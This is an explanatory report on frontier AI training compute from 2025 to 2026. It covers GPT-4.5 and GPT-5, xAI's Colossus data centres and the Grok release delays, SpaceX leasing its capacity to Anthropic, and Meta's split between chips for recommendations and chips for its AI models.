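Most users compared GPT-4.5 with the models they already had. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models, and each had made GPT-4.5 somewhat less surprising. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that everything about GPT-4.5 was a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025) quotes him as calling it a measure of what a developer gets from pre-training a bigger model alone.

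Two facts favour the sceptics. OpenAI's staff said that from GPT-4.5 onwards, a lack of data limited some parts of training more than a lack of compute did, so more chips alone might help less in future. And GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released less than two months after GPT-4.5 at a much lower price, scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified against GPT-4.5's 38.0%. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so better training methods had outdone sheer size even without long reasoning. GPT-4.5 stayed slightly ahead on science questions and on OpenAI's own test of following difficult instructions.

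### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to a change in where extra compute improved models most. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more effective. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pre-training compute to about a tenth and get the same performance.

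In its hypothetical example, which uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or trained a smaller model for long enough to use as much compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had neither the time nor the chips. Developers have to run many experiments to make post-training work, and these are slower and more expensive with a large model. They also need good training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been waiting for GPT-5 since November 2023.

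The cost of serving the model may also have mattered, though Epoch AI is unsure how much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the launch that OpenAI could have made another giant model, but that chips were so scarce it would have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it. OpenAI had therefore tried to keep inference costs down.

A GPT-5 of the traditional size was unlikely anyway, because it would have taken too many of OpenAI's chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. At the earlier rule of thumb of 1e21 FLOP per H100 per month, 200,000 H100s would take five months. Using half of the company's chips for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", You told Transformer, because it also needed them for experiments and for its users.

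GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4 and used about ten times as much compute, an increase of about 3.2-fold a year. OpenAI's electrical capacity grew at a similar rate over the same period. At threefold a year, a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would take a little over four years, arriving in spring 2027. At 4.5-fold a year, the faster estimate of how OpenAI's stock of compute grew in 2025, it would take about three years. Both calculations assume that the largest training run uses a steady share of that stock. Someone who did this calculation in 2024 would have had good reason to doubt that such a model could appear in the summer of 2025.

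Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on research compute to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run was smaller. In the illustration above, the new methods save $180 million on one run, which is small next to an increase of about $4 billion. The 2024 figure is uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread the cost of its research hardware over several years.

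The claim that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's depends on what counts as training. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of the larger model's compute arguably belongs in the total. A small model can also take a lot of compute if the developer trains it for long enough. A forum commenter calculated an extreme case with 260 billion active parameters, about 310 trillion tokens and as much chip time for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. It would take 350 million H100-hours and cost $700 million to $1 billion. That is near the top of the range that Epoch AI's estimates imply for GPT-4.5, which is 86 to 396 million H100-hours. The commenter considered so many tokens unlikely, and Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 used less compute is still better supported.

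Nesov's forecast was only half right for the same reasons. He judged the hardware well, and large training systems did produce GPT-4.5 on time. But models of that size did not become ubiquitous in 2025, because developers found better uses for the hardware than the largest possible pre-training run. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

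### How GPT-5's reception changed expectations

GPT-5 had a bad launch. Users ran into usage limits and lost older models they liked, and the software meant to choose the right version of GPT-5 for each question did not work properly. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the newspaper that people had expected something totally new and had not got it. Marcus argued that GPT-5 had been the central test of whether scaling could lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, or AGI), and that GPT-5 had failed the test.

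The idea spread quickly in Washington. Dave Kasten, whose acquaintances there ask him about AI policy, said that within a week many people who barely used AI had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. He did not think it was one. The *Financial Times* cited analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to making American chips and models dominant worldwide.

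This is weak evidence of a change in policy. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had been arguing for months before the launch that the United States should aim for the largest share of the world market. GPT-5 gave people who already agreed with him a convenient new argument. The change in expectations is more plausible than any effect on decisions, but the evidence for it is also mostly anecdotal.

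Other commentators thought those who were disappointed were making the wrong comparison. The policy analyst Dean Ball said that leading models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025, from GPT-4 Turbo to o3, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Much of the progress since GPT-4 had therefore reached the public before GPT-5 did. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that progress looks slower to people who follow only the quick, cheap models than to those who follow the slower, more expensive ones.

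If a developer releases four models in two years instead of one, each improvement looks smaller even though the total is the same. The public saw many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but people who remembered only those two names expected to see all the progress at once.

GPT-5 was also a poor test of what larger clusters could do, because OpenAI had not used one to train a much larger model. Its disappointing launch was evidence about OpenAI's choices and products, but not about the data centres then under construction, which had not yet produced a model.

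### Lockwood's case against giant supercomputers

In 2026 Lockwood argued that the lesson of GPT-4.5 still held and that AI no longer needs ever-larger supercomputers, because the biggest training runs cause too much trouble for too little improvement. His experience makes him a valuable source on the trouble. Developers used chips straight off the production line, with new processors, network cards and software, so they met faults that nobody had seen before. Highly skilled engineers had to watch the run day and night, and the company paid for the chips whether they worked or not. A run could also go wrong after weeks of apparently normal progress and leave the model useless.

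His inference about the hardware behind OpenAI's first reasoning model is weaker, because it rests mostly on what Microsoft and OpenAI didn't say. He infers that it was a smaller, older cluster because the model came out shortly before GPT-4.5, Microsoft mentioned no second giant machine, and OpenAI never published a video about how hard the training was. He also estimates from the price that GPT-4.5 needed about 120 chips to answer a request, which assumes that OpenAI made the same profit margin on it as on GPT-4o.

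Lockwood uses data from about two dozen training runs to show what developers do now. Most of the runs took hours or days on moderate-sized clusters. He does not identify the developers, so the sample may contain few or none of the largest runs. He now works for VAST, which sells data storage for AI systems and has a commercial interest in how its customers build their clusters. He describes the talk as part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion.

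If giant clusters are unnecessary, companies must have some other reason to keep building them, which Lockwood says is mostly sunk cost. Microsoft bought the site of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in mid-2023, soon after GPT-4 made scaling look unbeatable, and expected to complete it in 2026. On this view, a new data centre reflects what its owner believed about AI two or three years earlier. This lag matters to outside observers, but sunk cost cannot explain decisions companies made after GPT-4.5. For example, Transformer reports that Google's parent company raised its spending plans for 2025 to $85 billion, and that OpenAI signed deals that could commit it to more than $1 trillion.

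Lockwood accepts that large clusters still save time. If the work divides perfectly, a job that takes a month on 10,000 chips would take about three days on 100,000, and developers would discover a failed experiment much sooner. So a bigger cluster could shorten the delay before release even if the model is no larger.

Transformer had argued before Lockwood's talk that the pause in enlarging pre-training runs was temporary. According to its article, companies had paused because they were short of chips and because post-training offered cheaper gains. Transformer expected new data centres to relieve the shortage, and the rapid growth of post-training to use up the cheap gains. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer that starts by spending a hundredth as much on post-training as on pre-training would spend equal amounts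 on both after eight months, and any further increase would be as expensive as a larger pre-training run.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* gives inference costs as another reason to pre-train larger models. Reasoning models become expensive to serve when they need very long chains of reasoning, and a larger pre-trained model may reach the answer in fewer tokens. For a company with many users, the savings could cover the cost of the extra training.

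These sources are not fully independent. Transformer relies heavily on Epoch AI's analysis and on interviews with You, and its author discloses that they copy-edited the Epoch AI article. The author's partner works at Google DeepMind. But the argument makes predictions that can be tested against later models. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 unless shortages of good data and training tasks prevented it, and You did not expect a pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027. The first evidence on whether larger runs had returned came in 2026, from the models that followed the opening of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene.

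## xAI's Colossus clusters and Grok

OpenAI kept the hardware behind GPT-4 secret, but xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023, was far more open. Musk announced chip counts and opening dates for its two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, known as Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and release targets for its Grok models. His rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and in May he said it would become SpaceXAI, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public that summer, it had to describe the data centres to investors. Outsiders can therefore check Musk's announcements against satellite images, a stock-market filing and the models xAI released.

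### Colossus 1, Grok 3 and Grok 4

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared at a former Electrolux factory. By 2 September, 100,000 H100s were running there. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the filing for its share sale, states that the first cluster took 122 days to bring online, close to the 131 days between Epoch AI's two dates. Using an existing building helped xAI finish in far less than the usual two years or so.

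xAI also installed its own gas turbines. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, writes that they first ran without Clean Air Act permits because xAI classified them as temporary. The turbine permit among Epoch AI's sources dates from July 2025, ten months after the 100,000 chips started work. Permits are often an early sign of a new data centre, but this one came too late to be any use as a warning.

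xAI then doubled the cluster. Buntz (2025), in *Grok-5*, gives the company's figure of another 92 days, which would put 200,000 chips in place by about the start of December 2024. Epoch AI dates that milestone to 17 February 2025, when xAI said it was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. The difference of about two and a half months could be the time between installing the chips and getting them to work together.

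xAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok 3, and in September 2024 Fortune (2024) quoted Musk as hoping to release the model by December. It came out on 17 February 2025. Grok 4 followed on 9 July.

| Model | Starting point | Lag to release |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 100,000 chips running, 2 September 2024 | 5.5 months |
| Grok 4 | 100,000 chips running, 2 September 2024 | 10.2 months |
| Grok 4 | 200,000 chips running, 17 February 2025 | 4.7 months |

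Grok 3's lag was less than half the twelve months assumed earlier for the industry. xAI had planned a model for the cluster before the cluster was ready, and can't have held the finished model back for long.

Grok 4 has two possible lags because it was probably trained on the cluster at both sizes. In November 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were therefore the same size, which fits xAI's description of Grok 4 at launch as a continuation of Grok 3, with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. xAI could therefore have done the pre-training on the original 100,000 chips and most of the reinforcement learning on the larger cluster.

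Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5e26 FLOP, some 23 times the leaked figure for GPT-4. At the rule of thumb of 1e21 FLOP per H100 per month, 200,000 chips could do that in two and a half months. If Colossus 1 had only trained Grok 4 from September 2024 to July 2025, it could have reached about 1.5e27 FLOP. Even with complete information about the chips, an outsider who knew nothing about the training run could therefore have overestimated the model's compute threefold.

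Grok 4 was one of the best models of its day, but all this compute did not give it a clear lead. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks after Grok 4 and had probably trained it with less compute than either GPT-4.5 or Grok 4. On the science test GPQA, xAI reported about 88% for Grok 4 and OpenAI about 86% for GPT-5. GPT-4.5, which relied almost entirely on pre-training, had scored about 17 points lower than Grok 4, even though it may have used nearly as much compute. METR first estimated that Grok 4 could complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person 1 hour 50 minutes, and that GPT-5 could complete half of those that take 2 hours 17 minutes, but the margins of error are wide and overlap.

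SpaceX tells investors that Grok reached frontier-level performance in scientific reasoning within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers reported. The company bases this claim on GPQA alone. By June 2026, Grok 4 ranked below models from more than ten competitors, including several Chinese companies, as the Swedish news site Omni reported in *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*. The ranking shows that a large cluster can give a developer only a short lead. It isn't evidence that xAI wasted its compute, because many of the higher-ranked models were newer and benefited from better training methods.

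### Colossus 2 and the first gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing for the second site to 28 February 2025 and the start of its first cluster, with about 110,000 GB200 chips, to 19 October. SpaceX says it brought the cluster online in 91 days, but Epoch AI's dates are 233 days apart. SpaceX must have started counting well after the land clearing, perhaps when it began installing equipment.

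On 17 January 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Satellite images did not support the gigawatt claim. Epoch AI's estimate for 13 January was still 239 MW of IT power. Even if Musk meant the power of the whole facility, including cooling, the total would have been about 335 MW at Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4. 3DTested, which reproduces the post, reports that the cooling equipment visible from above could support 350 MW.

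Some news outlets repeated the claim without checking it. The News International's *Elon Musk's xAI launches world's first Gigawatt AI supercluster* compared the site's electricity use with San Francisco's peak demand. It also said xAI needed the cluster to train Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier.

The site did grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power rose from 490 MW in early April to 946 MW in mid-June, and was still 946 MW in September. With cooling included, the site probably passed 1 GW by June. Someone who believed Musk in January would have overestimated its power about fourfold, but would have been only five months early. Epoch AI does not expect the site to reach the 1.5 GW promised for April until February 2027.

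SpaceX's June filing is hard to reconcile with the January post. In it, the company told investors that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together provided about 1.0 GW of compute power, and listed the first gigawatt-scale training cluster among its achievements for 2026. SpaceX later reported 1.7 GW of computing capacity for 30 September, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. Epoch AI's September estimates for the two sites add up to about 1.3 GW of IT power. The gap of about 0.4 GW could come from other sites, new equipment that Epoch AI had not yet counted, or a different definition of capacity.

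### The wait for Grok 5

Colossus 2 was supposed to produce Grok 5, and Musk's target dates for that model have kept moving.

| Date of statement | Musk's target |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Release in the first quarter of 2026 |
| August 2026 | Release before the end of 2026 |
| 10 November 2026 | Better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months" |

The August target comes from an earnings call transcript published by SpaceX (2026). The latest target is January or February 2027, about a year later than the date Musk gave in November 2025.

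It isn't clear how long SpaceXAI has been training Grok 5. IBTimes UK reported in November 2025 that the model was in training, and SpaceX told investors in May and June 2026 that it was being trained at Colossus 2, but these may not be the same run. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, recounts a March 2026 post in which Musk said xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations. The rebuild could well have meant restarting training, though SpaceX has not said so.

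The public got several smaller releases instead of Grok 5. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 and said it had trained the model on tens of thousands of GB300 chips. Epoch AI's images suggest that the first large group of GB300s at Colossus 2 began operating between mid-January and early April. If SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 there, the lag was three to six months, about the same as for Grok 3.

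Grok 4.5 was a poor guide to what the whole of Colossus 2 could do. The site had about 440,000 chips by mid-June, so even 90,000 would have been only a fifth of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk called the model "Opus-class", after Anthropic's Opus models, but faster and cheaper. It was certainly cheaper. CNA gives its price as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8.

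On the August earnings call, Musk expected Grok 4.6 in a week and Grok 4.7 in three or four weeks. He was right about Grok 4.6, which came out on 12 August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, nearly seven weeks after the call (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). Musk's forecasts for nearly finished models have been much more accurate than his forecasts for Grok 5.

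Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 10 November. Musk said it had finished pre-training and was going through reinforcement learning, and that he planned to release it to some users that week. When asked how it compared with Claude Opus 5.5, he replied "Not as good", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes him explaining that the delay occurred because engineers had rewritten the software for reinforcement learning and inference from scratch and some of the training data had needed a lot of cleaning.

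By early December 2026, Grok 4.7 was apparently still the newest Grok model in general release. The model that Colossus 2 was meant for had not appeared, more than thirteen months after the cluster began operating. The chips had arrived quickly, so the delay must have come mostly from the software, the data or the training itself. Outsiders know about these problems only because Musk talks about them.

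### Why SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which it put at over 220,000 chips and 300 MW. SpaceX had built the cluster to train Grok, and it would now serve one of Grok's main competitors. Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, wrote that the company would use it for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

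SpaceX's filing gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. This covers Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, though news reports sometimes treat it as the rent for Colossus 1 alone. The amended version of 3 June lists approximately 325,000 chips across the two sites, so about 100,000 are at Colossus 2. In the original version of 20 May, which Willison (2026) quotes, either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. The amended version allows this only after the first three months.

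SpaceX presents the lease as a business strategy. It tells investors that renting out some of its capacity earns money and still lets it take the chips back for its own projects. It also says it has enough compute for both its own models and Anthropic. Bavto (2026) reports that SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the company was recovering its investment in less than a year.

That payback time looks optimistic for the original Anthropic contract. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion and that of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion (about $81,000 per chip). On those figures, the chips Anthropic rents would have cost about $21 billion, or 17 months of rent before running costs. Google's contract fits the claim better. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 chips. At Colossus 2's average cost per chip, the rent would cover them in less than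 ten months.

Outside commentators have offered less flattering explanations. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026) describes the rent as a way to offset the AI division's operating loss, which was $2.469 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Three months of full rent, $3.75 billion, would exceed that loss. measuredai goes further, calling the leases partly a concession that Grok had underperformed, since a developer that needed all these chips for its own models would have few to spare.

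The financial explanation is easy to accept, and SpaceX's own account differs from it mainly in tone. It is harder to say how much Grok's weakness contributed. If SpaceX had rented out only Colossus 1, it might have been finding a use for older hardware after moving training to the new site. Colossus 1's mix of chip types also suits inference better than one large training run, because separate user requests can run on different chips. But SpaceX also rented out newer chips at Colossus 2 while it was training Grok 5 there and the model was already late. This suggests either that SpaceXAI couldn't make good use of more chips or that SpaceX valued the rent more than finishing Grok 5 sooner. Musk's remarks about Grok 4.8 make the first possibility more believable, though he made them six months after the deal.

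Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reported in October that SpaceX now earns its AI revenue mainly from renting capacity to data-centre customers rather than from its own models. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of the company's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Anthropic's payments could rise to about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026).

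Because of the lease, outsiders can't reliably tell who will benefit from a cluster by looking at who owns it. In mid-June 2026, the two sites had about 670,000 chips, of which 325,000 were helping Anthropic serve its customers. That left about 345,000 for SpaceXAI, including some for Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had agreed to buy. Someone who credited every chip to the owner would have given SpaceXAI almost twice as many as it had left and missed Anthropic's share entirely.

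The change of use was just as hard to see. Epoch AI noticed no major changes at Colossus 1 between February and June, although the site had passed from Grok's developer to Anthropic. Anyone still waiting for it to produce a new Grok model would have been watching a cluster that was now running Claude for its users. The change could also be reversed quickly. Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice once the minimum terms in the current contracts end, in January and March 2027, so several hundred thousand chips could change users in less time than SpaceX took to build Colossus 1.

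## Meta and the question of what the chips are used for

At the end of 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had about a tenth of the world's AI compute. That was more than OpenAI rented, but Meta's AI models were well behind OpenAI's. Unlike SpaceX, which had given up part of its hardware to other developers, Meta kept nearly all of its chips, but it used many of them to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Outsiders could therefore learn little about Meta's next AI model from its chip purchases, because they didn't know how many of the chips Meta used for such models.

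### Behemoth and Muse Spark

In 2024, Meta looked like a serious competitor. It trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, with about twice GPT-4's training compute, and late in the year it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its next models. In April 2025, it released two Llama 4 models but not the largest, Llama 4 Behemoth. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta had postponed Behemoth from April to June and then to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta had never announced a release date, and it never released the model.

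According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 H100s. That is about a third of the cluster it had built for such models, and about 4% of the 829,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta owned at the end of 2024. Behemoth was still the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025.

Meta responded by rebuilding its AI organisation. In June 2025 it set up a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, largely to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the unit "industry-leading levels of compute", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July.

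The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a year after the smaller Llama 4 models. Meta had more than 2 million H100e but chose to start with a small model. Its *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as small and fast by design, because the company wanted to test its methods on each generation before training a bigger one.

Muse Spark was much better than its predecessors, scoring 52 on a general index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. It did less well on a test of office work, scoring 1,427 points against 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

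Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) were less impressed in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis article, finding that Muse Spark trailed two publicly downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Meta admitted to weaknesses in coding and long tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that a July update, Muse Spark 1.1, still ranked below the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on a coding leaderboard.

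### How Meta divides its chips

Recommendation systems choose the posts, videos and advertisements that each user sees. Meta's are also large AI models, and the company trains some of them on thousands of chips. It credits better recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spent watching Instagram videos. Meta's advertising brings in more than $200 billion a year, so even a small improvement can pay for a lot of hardware.

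Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.87 to 2.84 million. About 1.72 million of these were running, and the rest had been bought but not yet installed. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, so Meta had no lead in running chips, even counting those used for its recommendation systems. Epoch AI assigns about 52% of Meta's running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds a small amount of rented capacity, for a total of about 1.0 million H100e.

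The 52% is the weakest part of the calculation. Its plausible range is 33% to 81%, and Epoch AI admits the estimate is rough. It rests partly on podcast remarks by analysts, who thought in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's chips.

In its results for the first quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) said that most of the year's capital spending would go to its core business. This leaves the recommendation systems' share of AI spending unclear, because the core business also needs things other than AI chips. Suppose that 70% of capital spending was for AI and that the other 30% all counted as core business. Meta's statement would be true whether the core business received 51% of the total or 80%. In the first case, recommendation systems got 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending. In the second, they got 50% of the total, or 71% of the AI spending.

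### How much compute the leading developers use

Google has the same problem on a larger scale, because it also rents chips to outside customers. It owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. Google says about half of its compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that half is used for DeepMind's work, because cloud customers use DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall.

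Epoch AI published its first compute estimates for five leading developers in May 2026 and warned that they were more tentative than its usual work. It put OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic at 1 million or more and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. It thought DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's compute and that Meta Superintelligence Labs had less than OpenAI. In September, Epoch AI replaced these figures with a fuller set, shown here with its separate estimates for a year earlier.

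| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

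The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's electrical capacity at 1.4 GW. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which would suggest a smaller stock, but it uses cheaper chips and may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

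In its May article, Epoch AI concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's running AI compute. The newer figures add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world total if chips take one quarter to install. If installation takes two quarters, the world total falls to 12 million. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from chip purchases, would also fall, and the five would have about 47%. Adding the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models could bring the share to about half, so the finding is likely but not certain.

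Epoch AI thinks the remaining chips are probably used for recommendation systems and AI for images, biology and robotics, and by smaller language-model developers and companies that run freely downloadable models, among others. As long as others hold so many chips, the leading developers can expand faster than the world's chip supply, though perhaps only for a few years.

Even with a correct count of the chips in use, outside observers would have struggled to predict Behemoth's failure. At the end of 2024, Meta, Anthropic and xAI each had between 200,000 and 250,000 H100e for their AI models, by Epoch AI's middle estimates. Over the following months, xAI released Grok 3 and Anthropic's models beat OpenAI's at coding, while Meta abandoned Behemoth, its largest model. Meta's figure is very uncertain, but a chip shortage is unlikely to be the main reason Behemoth failed.

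### Experiments and final training runs

A developer must also divide its own share between serving users, running experiments and training the models it will release. OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best-documented example. Epoch AI took its figures from reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times*, which give $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had spread the research cost over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $6.8 billion. OpenAI owned hardly any chips at the time, so this total covers nearly all the compute it used.

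Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs. It counted models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the estimated number of chips by the length of the run and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. For the other models, it estimated the training compute in FLOP and converted that into a cost.

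The final runs cost about $500 million, or 7% of the total. Inference took 26%. The remaining two-thirds went to experiments and other preparatory work, which would include an unreleased model such as Behemoth.

The result doesn't depend much on the details of GPT-4.5. At the top of all three ranges, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion for training and research. Two other weaknesses are more serious. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last three months of the year were projections. Denain and Wu also point out that chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably made up a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

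If a final training run takes only a tenth of the research budget, the size of a developer's chip fleet does little to determine the size of its next model. The developer could spend 5% or 20% of the budget on the run, a fourfold difference, with the same chips. With GPT-5, for example, OpenAI's final run probably shrank while its research spending grew.

The same division of compute makes fleet size a better guide to progress over the following years. A larger fleet allows more experiments, and a method that works can improve every later model. Meta's rebuild may be an example. Meta reported that its new methods matched the performance of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It said this improvement took nine months, whereas a company whose compute triples every year needs about 25 months to get a tenfold increase from hardware alone.

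But the improvement is Meta's own measurement, made by fitting a curve to a series of small models, and Maverick was a weak starting point. Some of the gain probably came from researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI and elsewhere, who already knew what worked there. A company that is behind can learn from the leaders and skip some of the experiments they had to run. MiniMax fits this idea, since it used a larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

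### How quickly the division can change

Meta could use the chips that run Instagram's recommendations today to train a model next year. On an earnings call in October 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta was building capacity early in case superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrived soon. If it took longer, Meta would use the extra compute in its core business (Meta, 2025). Under this plan, Meta earns money from recommendations on chips that its AI laboratory may need later. An outsider who ignored those chips would have underestimated how much compute Meta could put into training once its priorities changed.

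Meta's priorities changed in the second half of 2025, when Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Epoch AI thinks a larger share of Meta's chips probably went to the laboratory as a result, but Meta hasn't published any figures. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips Meta was running tripled in 2025, while the laboratory's compute quadrupled. That difference comes mostly from Epoch AI's assumptions, so it can't confirm the shift.

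Moving chips that already work is faster than renting new ones. In 2025, Meta signed cloud contracts together worth roughly $7 billion to $8 billion a year, including one with CoreWeave for $14.2 billion through 2031. CoreWeave's accounts imply that in early 2026 Meta was paying at most a third of that contract's eventual annual rate.

In *Meta Compute*, another SemiAnalysis article, Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) expected Meta to rent some of its chips to other AI developers, as SpaceX had done. They calculated that 200 MW of capacity could earn $10 billion a year at SpaceX's prices, and said that a 90-day cancellation clause would let Meta take the chips back for its own laboratory. They believed that most of Meta's new capacity was still going to the laboratory.

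The first large models from this effort were Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta released in October 2026. Meta trained them at Prometheus, its data centre in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* dates the first working buildings there to September and October 2025, and estimates the site's capacity at 419,000 H100e by January 2026 and 536,000 by the end of August. Meta therefore released the models about twelve months after the site began operating, and about nine months after most of its present capacity was running. Meta calls the site "gigawatt-scale", but Epoch AI put its IT power at 471 MW in August and doesn't expect it to pass 1 GW until July 2028.

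Meta said that its new models had caught up with the frontier, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. Artificial Analysis's index largely supports this. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In July, Kan and colleagues had written that Meta would not match Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of 2026 even if all went well. They based their optimism on Meta's data and staff as well as its compute. A forecast of a leading model based only on Meta's hardware at the end of 2025 would have looked wrong in April and nearly right in October.

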